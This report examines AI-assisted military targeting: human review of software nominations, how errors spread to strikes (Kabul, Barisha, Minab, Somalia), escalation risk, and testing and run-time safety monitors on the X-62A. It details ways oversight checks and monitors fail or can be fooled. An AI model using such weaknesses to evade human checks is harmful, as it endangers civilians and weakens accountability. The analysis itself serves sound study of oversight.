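The time available to review each nomination depends on the number of nominations and reviewers. If software produces 300 nominations an hour and three people review them, they have 36 seconds for each. Giving each one two minutes would take ten reviewers. The officer who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each had even less time. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect that AI searching satellite images could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, leaving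 a long queue for human analysts.

More time does little to help a reviewer who can see only what the software saw. A view from another direction, a different sensor or a call to someone nearby could reveal a mistake that an hour with the original image would not. A reviewer who studies the picture before seeing the label also has a chance to form an independent opinion, as the people who had not watched the robot did.

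A reviewer who knows that the software is less accurate in snow can check its output more carefully after a snowfall. A list of known failures, with pictures, helps reviewers do this much more than an average accuracy figure. The Patriot crew's training suggests that people also need to practise on false alarms, since someone who has only seen the system get things right has no experience of what a mistake looks like.

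An operator needs more than a "reject" button to have the authority to stop a strike. An officer who refuses a target nominated by the software may have to answer for it if the target was a launcher that fires the next day, but one who approves a wrong target can blame the software. Refusing is harder still when commanders reward the number of targets struck. A refusal also has no effect if the weapon is already out of contact.

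Even with all of this, a reviewer checks only what the software has put forward. Lowrance and colleagues propose that analysts also search samples of images without hints from the AI to find targets the software missed. The same practice could reveal unmarked civilians near a target, although their paper proposes it for missed targets.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Lowrance and colleagues, writing at the US Army War College, propose a design that rations human attention according to the AI's confidence in each target and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. When confidence and risk tolerance are both high, software carries out every step up to the final approval, which a person always gives. When both are low, a person verifies the result of each step. In between, people step in only if the AI's confidence or its estimate of the danger to others fails a strict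 test.

Giving low-confidence identifications extra checks is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers if low confidence identifies the mistakes, as it often will. But Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence cannot serve as an independent check, because it shares the model's blind spots. A combine harvester that the software confidently labels a tank would get no extra checks, while a blurred but genuine tank would get several.

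Lowrance and colleagues also argue that commanders can relax the earlier checks because an officer makes the final decision. But that officer would be judging information the AI had selected and assembled, so the final check would be weakest when the earlier ones had been left out. The researchers had not yet tested the design with real users and suggested experiments as a next step.

An explanation might help a reviewer more than a score, for example by highlighting the part of the image that led to the label. If the software called a vehicle a rocket launcher because of a ladder on its roof, the reviewer could see the mistake at once. However, *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment on search and rescue with a robot in which people came to understand the robot better, but the team did not necessarily perform better. The paper's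 own simulation assumes that good explanations help people learn, and it had no human participants, so it cannot show whether they do. An explanation also comes from the system under review, and a plausible reason for a wrong label could make a reviewer more willing to accept it.

### Alerts that follow the eyes

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested alerts intended to remedy lapses of attention. Twenty-five students, most with military training, each commanded a simulated mission in which three unmanned aircraft searched for missile sites along a convoy's route. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. A message or a flashing box appeared if the student did not look at the relevant place within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of an aircraft. Each student did one session with the alerts and one without.

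Scores were higher with the alerts, but only among students who had done the session without them first. Those who started with the alerts did about equally well in both sessions. This would be expected if the alerts helped about as much as one session of practice, because the first group had both the alerts and more practice in its second session, while the second group had the alerts in one session and more practice in the other.

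The alerts did not make students significantly faster at their first decision after an interruption, and 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the alerts. Jei and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have worked without people being aware of them. That is possible, but it makes the improvement harder to explain and gives more reason to repeat the experiment.

The simulator also had an exact record of events, so it could always detect when a student had missed something. Software on a real mission can flag only the changes it has detected. It might usefully warn operators who have not looked at the target since locking on, but it cannot warn them when its own label is wrong.

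### Forced delays and second reviewers

A forced delay gives the operator time but nothing else a check needs. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, people had 30 seconds to veto each automatic shot, and they still overlooked aircraft that needed attention. The study did not measure how many wrong shots they would have stopped. A delay is probably more useful if the operator has a specific task to do in that time, such as viewing the target from a second aircraft.

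It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. In that experiment, the aircraft fired when the 30 seconds ran out. If it had instead held fire until someone approved, a distracted operator would have missed a chance to attack but would not have hit the wrong target by neglect. Waiting for approval is usually better when the target is a parked truck, but not when it is a missile about to hit a ship, which is why air-defence systems have modes that fire unless someone stops them.

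Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 30 percent of the wrong nominations, and they miss them independently, both will miss only 9 percent. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and tends to go along with it, the figure could stay close to 30 percent. Two people looking at the same blurred image will also tend to make the same mistake, even if neither knows what the other decided.

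The OFFSET shift with two commanders shows how easily adding a second person leads to dividing the work. Another team had the north of the town, and these two commanders split the southern half into west and east. The first reported a lower workload because the second could be trusted to look after the rest. The second found the work harder, partly because it was not always clear whose orders had caused what was happening near the boundary. Sharing the work was sensible, but it did not mean that anyone was checking it twice. A real second review would require the second person to judge the target without seeing the first person's answer, preferably using different information, and would take about twice as many trained people.

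### Distrusting a system that is right

Operators can also reject good advice. The people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment who knew least about AI had a slight tendency to do this. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven may have been right to do so, because so many of its detections were false, but a unit that stops using bad software may also refuse the improved version a year later. It could then miss a correct warning of an attack on friendly troops, or a correct detection of people in a building that is about to be struck.

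In the worst known case in air defence, a crew failed to use correct data from its combat system, which had the same effect as distrusting it. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an air attack, reported that it was descending towards them. The crew would have had a better chance of recognising the airliner if they had relied more on the system's data.

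Telling operators to be more sceptical is therefore not enough. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and three reviewers each go through the whole list:

| Reviewer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses 60 percent at random | 360 | 40 | 10% |
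| Refuses 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones | 855 | 20 | 2% |

The second reviewer refuses far more nominations than the third and so looks much stricter. These refusals let fewer wrong attacks go ahead than approving everything would, but each approval is just as likely to be wrong, and most of the correct targets are lost. The third reviewer refuses only 125 nominations, but is the only one who can tell correct nominations from wrong ones.

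An armed force cannot tell these reviewers apart by counting refusals. It could add nominations it knows are wrong to the queue, in a form that could never lead to a strike, and record how many each reviewer catches. This would also give reviewers regular practice with false alarms. However, the planted errors would have to resemble those the software makes, and they could not include kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

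## How errors become mistaken strikes

After one reviewer has approved a wrong target nomination, an analyst, a lawyer, a commander or a pilot can still stop it. Whether they do depends largely on the information they have. If they all work from the same image or database entry, they will probably repeat the first reviewer's mistake, and do so with more confidence because several colleagues have already agreed.

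### How an error passes down the targeting cycle

Suppose a surveillance drone films a farmer's lorry with irrigation pipes stacked on the back, and the recognition software labels it a rocket launcher.

| Step | What happens | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software labels the lorry a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.6 | One stretch of video |
| Fix | An analyst confirms the position and enters "rocket launcher" in a database | The label and the same video |
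| Track | A second drone follows the lorry to a barn | The database entry |
| Target | A planner picks a weapon, a lawyer reads the file and an officer approves the attack | The entry, plus a track that ends at a "hiding place" |
| Engage | A drone's operator sees a lorry where the order said there would be one, and fires | The order |
| Assess | An analyst sees a burnt lorry and records a launcher destroyed | The entry and video of the wreck |

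By the time the file reaches the lawyer, it contains a label, a position, a track and a barn, but still only one observation about what the lorry is. The score of 0.6 is also missing, because the database has no field for uncertainty. The second drone's crew had the best chance to catch the mistake because they saw the lorry from another angle, but their orders were to follow a launcher, and nobody asked them whether the lorry was one.

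Adding reviewers helps only with mistakes that are visible in the file. Suppose 100 wrong nominations go through three reviewers, each of whom independently catches 80 percent of the visible mistakes. If all 100 mistakes are visible, 20 get past the first reviewer, 4 past the second and about 1 past the third. But if 30 of them come from an outdated record that the file repeats, those 30 get past everyone, and about 31 wrong targets remain. A fourth reviewer with the same file would change almost nothing, while a phone call to someone who lives near the target might reveal some of the 30.

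### Five times the tempo

The number of mistakes can also grow faster than the number of targets. In this invented example, one nomination in ten is wrong, reviewers approve every correct nomination, and forces attack every approved target.

| | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 500 |
| Share of wrong ones that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
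| Mistaken strikes | 20 | 250 |
| Mistaken strikes as a share of all strikes | 2.2% | 5.3% |

When the tempo rises fivefold, mistakes rise 12.5-fold. There are five times as many nominations, and the hurried reviewers miss half the errors instead of a fifth, which multiplies the mistakes by another 2.5. The volumes are realistic, since GZERO Media gave the same two figures for the targets Maven could process in a day before and after it gained language models. The error rates are made up, and no armed force publishes its own.

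If the software is wrong in 10 percent of 5,000 nominations, reviewers must catch 96 percent of the errors to let no more than 20 through. If they catch only half, the software's error rate would have to fall to 0.8 percent to meet the same limit. Better software could conceivably reach that rate when identifying parked bombers, but hardly when judging which people are fighters.

The fall from 80 to 50 percent is an assumption, and an army could avoid it by hiring more reviewers. But the number of reviewers is unlikely to rise fivefold, because armed forces buy this software partly to reduce staffing. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned of the same danger.

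### Kabul, 2021

People make such mistakes without AI too. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they linked to a second attack. Drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Analysts watched men load the car with what were almost certainly water containers and mistook them for explosives. When Ahmadi parked at home, a Reaper fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

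No public account describes AI helping to identify the car. As far as anyone knows, the tracking was also accurate, because the drones followed the same car all day. The mistake was the first judgement about whose car it was. Once the crews believed it belonged to an attacker, they mistook eight hours of ordinary errands for preparations for an attack.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, after The New York Times had identified Ahmadi. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile launch, but that the child was easy to miss.

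Supporters of AI can fairly cite this last detail as evidence for their view. Software that looks only for people does not get tired or form a theory about the driver, and it might have detected the child, but it would not have shown that Ahmadi worked for an aid group.

### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's history of Project Maven, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the labourers' vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left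 hand.

If this account is right, the software worked as its designers intended. It detected a real vehicle while most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. The mistake came when a person, in the middle of a raid, judged the nearby vehicle to be a threat. A detection at such a moment is easily read as a threat, because a commander with soldiers on the ground has seconds to decide what it means and good reason to fear the worst.

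The labourers might have got home if the software had missed them too, but the same detection might have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had carried armed men. High recall helps a force only if someone can then identify what the software has found.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so neither Barakat nor NPR could have asked about it at the time.

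### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Planners had selected the target with the Maven Smart System, although no drone was involved.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher total of 168, according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also cited "a reported 168" in March, in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). The lower count is probably more accurate, since it comes from a later investigation.

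The best account of the error comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, quoted anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

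The old entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. Preparing such lists once took staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders would normally all take part in the review that follows. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, confidence in the classification stayed high from one stage to the next.

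Several people seem to have relied on checks that nobody was making. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers normally look over each target in the last day or two before a strike, and they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd. The software might have spotted the new walls at once, but a reviewer would have had to become suspicious first.

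After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams to assess the risk to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut many of them by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. The Los Angeles Times cautions that such a review might not have caught the error. Still, someone whose job was to map the civilians around the target was more likely to find new information than someone rereading the file.

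The strike on the school stemmed from a human error made years before the war, and the site's record went uncorrected. No evidence suggests that recognition software mistook the school for a naval base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials quoted by The New York Times in March called the mistake "human error in wartime". It also reports a preliminary finding that the school was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The two statements are compatible, because the software processed a bad record quickly and some of the people using it apparently assumed that it had also checked the record.

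Albergotti's sources argue that AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search would have found the school. Their argument has some merit. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. But this also means that a useful check was technically possible when American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in a day without it.

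The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the school building they were aimed at. Its explanation of the error differs somewhat from the officials'. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts may be true. Planners who already believed that the building belonged to the Guard would have readily accepted a report that a commander was there.

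The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. An administration official said the country does not target civilians, and Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised Congress transparency, but by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Cooper has also said that people make the final decision on what to attack, and they apparently did so at Minab too, using the same wrong record.

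### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars and The Intercept is one of the few attempts to measure whether AI makes mistakes more or less common overall, which single cases cannot show. It uses reports of alleged US strikes in Somalia, collected by Airwars, to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the analysis, and the last row is derived from them.

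| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike.

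The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is uncertain because the numbers are small. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in 7) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in 5). A gap this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Several other things changed at about the same time. In 2017, Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules lowered the threshold for strikes, moved approval from the White House down the chain of command, and required less certainty that civilians would be safe, according to Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. The military also used more private contractors. Any of these changes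 could have both increased the number of strikes and made each one more dangerous.

The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than Maven, at least for the number of strikes. The Pentagon's yearly count of strikes more than doubled from 2016 to 2017, nearly all of that before Maven arrived, and then grew by less than a third in 2018. The special operators who disconnected Maven cannot have got many targets from it. Oladipo reports that the think tank New America counted 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his entire first term. Maven was already years old by then, so it cannot explain a jump that coincides so closely with a change of president.

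The analysis therefore cannot isolate Maven's effect, and Shabibi does not claim that it can. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which he says makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, all conducted under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest targets.

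The figures are more useful against the claim that Maven made strikes safer. A large improvement in precision ought to have lowered the toll per strike, and there is no sign of a drop, although looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit. According to Manson's book, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new and uncertain terrain, and at times fewer than 10 percent. These detection rates may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She adds that the operational risks of errors were lower there, presumably meaning the risks to the Americans.

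Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians if war comes, but it gave no figures on Somalia.

### Whether AI lowers or raises civilian harm

Expected civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike, and AI can move these two numbers in opposite directions. If it halves the harm per strike but triples the number of strikes, total harm rises by 50%. A manufacturer could then accurately report that strikes had become safer while an aid agency accurately reported more civilian deaths.

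Better identification does not always reduce the harm per strike. A man is easier to locate when he is asleep at home, but his children are usually there too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations by American and allied forces between 2007 and May 2025, which found at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded. Night strikes caused the largest share of these casualties. Wes Bryant, who used to work on civilian protection at the Pentagon, said forces may find it easier to locate a target inside a house at night. Software that always identified the target correctly would not protect the rest of the household unless it also counted them.

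The investigation linked the toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept. The timing in Somalia fits this explanation. If the rules allow an attack on a house with six people in it, identifying the house correctly will not protect them.

Whether AI raises or lowers harm depends more on what armed forces use it to look for than on how accurate it is. It could lower harm if they used it mainly to look for reasons not to strike. Software could watch for people walking into the target area, compare old satellite images with new ones, or search school directories for the address. Some of these checks now exist, including in Palantir's additions to Maven. In the cases with published details, though, the software mostly helped forces find or process targets.

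Outsiders also have trouble learning whether AI had any role in a strike. American aircraft struck targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, and one strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. Weeks later, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets for that day's attacks. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The two statements may concern different targets, but nobody outside the military can check.

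### Victims recorded as fighters

Armed forces can learn from a mistake only if they notice it, and they may miss one if nobody inspects the site of an air strike. On 1 April 2018, a US strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but the dead included a woman, Luul, and a child, Mariam. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted those two deaths a year later and called them its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon investigation concluded that the forces had followed standard procedures. If they had, the procedures allowed such a mistake.

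Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that all US actions there since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed 5 civilian deaths. Airwars also lists 3,192 to 4,877 militants reported killed. If 3 percent of the lower figure were actually civilians, that would add about 96 civilian deaths, more than Airwars' minimum estimate of 91.

The military replies that many allegations lack proof. Africa Command requires evidence that it more likely than not caused the harm. In September 2026 it said that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near the town of Jamaame did not meet this standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. It confirmed air strikes there on 14 and 15 November 2025. A UN-led monitoring network had recorded 12 deaths between 16 and 18 November, but from both ground fighting and air strikes, so the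 caution is understandable. The command did not specify whether it had interviewed survivors or hospital staff, so it is unclear how thoroughly it searched for evidence.

Misrecorded deaths also make a targeting system look better than it is. If 10 of 100 strikes hit the wrong people and analysts record 9 of those as successes, the official error rate is 1 percent. A commander could reasonably relax the checks on a system with that record. Engineers might also use the 9 strikes as examples of correct targets when they train the next version, which would learn to repeat the mistakes.

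### One flaw in many aircraft

A shared model changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 aircraft each have their own human analyst, and each analyst has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a water tanker for a fuel truck on a given day. There is one mistake a day on average, and there are more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. If all 100 aircraft instead run the same software, with a 1 percent chance on a given day that the latest update confuses the two vehicles, the average is still one mistake a day. But all 100 aircraft make the mistake on about one day in 100, and none of them make it on the other days.

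The second arrangement has an advantage, since engineers can correct every aircraft with one update, while training 100 people out of a tendency to err takes longer. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and if analysts record the burnt water tankers as fuel trucks, the flawed software may stay in use for weeks. Companies can often tolerate such a delay in civilian uses because they can refund a payment or restore a deleted account, but a software correction cannot help the people in the first hundred tankers struck.

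### How a mistaken attack can widen a war

A government whose people or property come under attack has to decide whether the attack was deliberate, often before anyone has investigated. In May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but marked the wrong building. The databases that officers checked for protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address, so the later checks repeated the error, as at Minab. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts. President Clinton apologised, Washington paid compensation and the dispute did not lead to fighting between the two countries.

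That dispute unfolded over days, which gave diplomats time to work. Suppose instead that two countries patrol a border with armed drones that return fire automatically within 10 seconds, and that an officer needs five minutes to find out what happened. If one drone mistakes a fishing boat or a flock of birds for an attack, the two sides could exchange fire 30 times before anyone knows the first shot was an error.

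RAND, an American research institute, explored this kind of danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted as governments in an East Asian crisis in which autonomous weapons were common. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is troubling because a government that signals resolve by taking people out of the loop also removes those best placed to stop a mistake. A single game can reveal this mechanism but cannot show how likely it is, and the result depends on how the designers expected the machines to behave.

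Other wargame evidence is more reassuring, but it only concerns attacks on drones. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that players responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Trump showed similar restraint after Iran shot down a drone in 2019. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could therefore make some crises safer. But a drone that strikes the wrong building kills the people inside just as a crewed aircraft would, and their government has no similar reason for restraint.

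Even terrible mistakes do not always widen wars. Iran, exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, did not escalate after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. A stronger country with fresh forces might have reacted very differently.

An attacker can reduce the danger by admitting a mistake quickly and offering proof. If software was involved, the proof would have to include what the system detected, which version was running and what the operator saw. Those records would also show an enemy how to deceive the system, so even a government that wanted to be believed would have a strong military reason to keep them secret.

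## Testing and technical limits

Faults found in testing do far less harm than those found after a strike, but the worst faults tend to be rare, so a test programme can easily end before one appears.

### How much a clean record proves

If software that recognises rocket launchers gets 300 test cases right in a row, it may be nearly perfect, or it may still fail once in every 500 cases. The statistical rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ n after n independent trials without a failure, which is about 1 percent for 300 trials.

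The rule is based on how often a worse system would pass by luck. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. Software that fails 1 percent of the time would therefore pass 300 trials in a row about one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Failures this still allows in 5,000 uses |
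|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10% | 500 |
| 300 | Below 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |

Maven can reportedly process about 5,000 targets a day, so even 3,000 trials without a failure would still be consistent with five mistakes a day. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, and testers would need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of "below 1 percent".

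Civil aviation sets a much stricter standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a limit of one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures. By the rule of three, proving that a system meets this limit through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. The whole Predator family, which includes the Reaper, has logged more than 9 million hours in over 30 years, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). At that pace, three billion hours would take about 10,000 years. Airliner makers therefore also analyse how each part can fail and what backs it up. This analysis is hard to do for a neural network, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows.

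### Why a clean record can stop counting

The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the software will meet in use, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. If only 30 of 3,000 failure-free trials took place in snow, they establish only that the failure rate in snow is below 10 percent, even though the full set would support a much lower limit. The trials also have to be independent, and ten minutes of video of one truck is closer to one trial than to thousands.

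Test results can understate how often the software will fail in combat, because an enemy will look for the conditions that make it fail. A paint pattern that makes the detector fail might appear in one test case in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers it can paint every truck that way.

Some of the most important conditions are hard to reproduce in tests. Defense One (2026) reports that drone jamming also disrupts aircraft navigation and mobile phones, so the US military can test it only in very particular circumstances. Even recent counter-drone exercises left jamming out. Participants and observers also said that data from one test are often not fully used to plan the next.

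Retraining creates another problem, because the new model is different software and its count of clean trials starts at zero. The old results are still some evidence, since most updates change little. Engineers can also rerun the old test cases on the new version in an afternoon, as long as nobody used those cases to train it. But if a company updates its software every night, no version will fly long enough to build much of a record.

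Simulation allows far more trials than flying, but a simulated aircraft may lack a real one's limits. The fighter-flying AI described below practised in "billions" of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers had to add one before the AI flew a real jet. A subtler problem appeared in early test flights, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. The AI was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and engineers added a limit on closing speed that the pilots suggested.

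### A simple monitor over a learned controller

If nobody can prove that a learned controller is safe, engineers can put something simpler in charge of stopping it. They call this run-time assurance. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers write each safety limit as something the aircraft can measure, such as a minimum height or 30 metres of separation from the lead aircraft.
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft within the limits, and verify it thoroughly.
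3. In flight, the learned controller proposes a command. Many times a second, a monitor calculates whether the backup manoeuvre would still work if the aircraft followed that command for another moment.
4. If it would, the command passes through unchanged.
5. If the margin is nearly gone, the monitor changes the command or switches to the backup, and returns control once the aircraft is safe.

The monitor has to predict the aircraft's path because an aircraft can be within a limit and already unable to stay there. Suppose the minimum height is 1,000 metres and the backup pulls the aircraft out of a dive at 30 metres per second squared. If the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the pull-out uses about 170 metres of height and half a second of delay uses another 50, so the monitor must act by about 1,220 metres. At 200 metres per second, it must act by about 1,770 metres. A jet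 descending through 1,500 metres at that speed is still above the minimum, but the backup can no longer keep it there.

F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, though it takes over from a human pilot rather than an unproven controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

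The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. It only has to maintain or recover safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A level turn is enough, even if the aircraft abandons its mission. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the learned controller without verifying the monitor again, a major advantage for software that changes overnight.

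The guarantee still depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft is heavier than the model assumes, it will need more height to pull out of a dive than the monitor allows.

### What flew on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In late 2022 the school and DARPA installed AI agents that could fly it. According to The Air Current, they kept an older safety system that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called a safety trip "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

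During the early flights, two pilots on board switched between AI agents to compare them. In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI. DARPA has kept the winner classified.

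Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. On either count, 21 flights without a pilot taking over support only the claim that pilots would take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. Strictly, they do not support even that, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing. The monitor and the people on board made the flights acceptably safe, as the school had planned.

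Singletary, Cohen and colleagues built a different monitor, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, instead of switching abruptly between them. A number between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. At 0 the aircraft follows only the pilot's command, at 1 it follows only the backup manoeuvre, and in between it combines the two.

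A human pilot then tried to break the limits by pushing the jet towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, flying at the edge of a forbidden area, and pulling hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. In one test the pilot kept this up for ten minutes. The monitor completed all 14 test points in five flights and kept the jet within every height and area limit, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The team had used a simplified model of how quickly the controls respond, and the real controls behaved differently.

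Fourteen successes alone would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 20 percent. This evidence is stronger because the pilot was looking for failures and the method has a mathematical proof, though the proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. The monitor also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the jet oscillated up and down when the pilot kept pushing toward it. The monitor was supervising a human pilot in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested similar limits on a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

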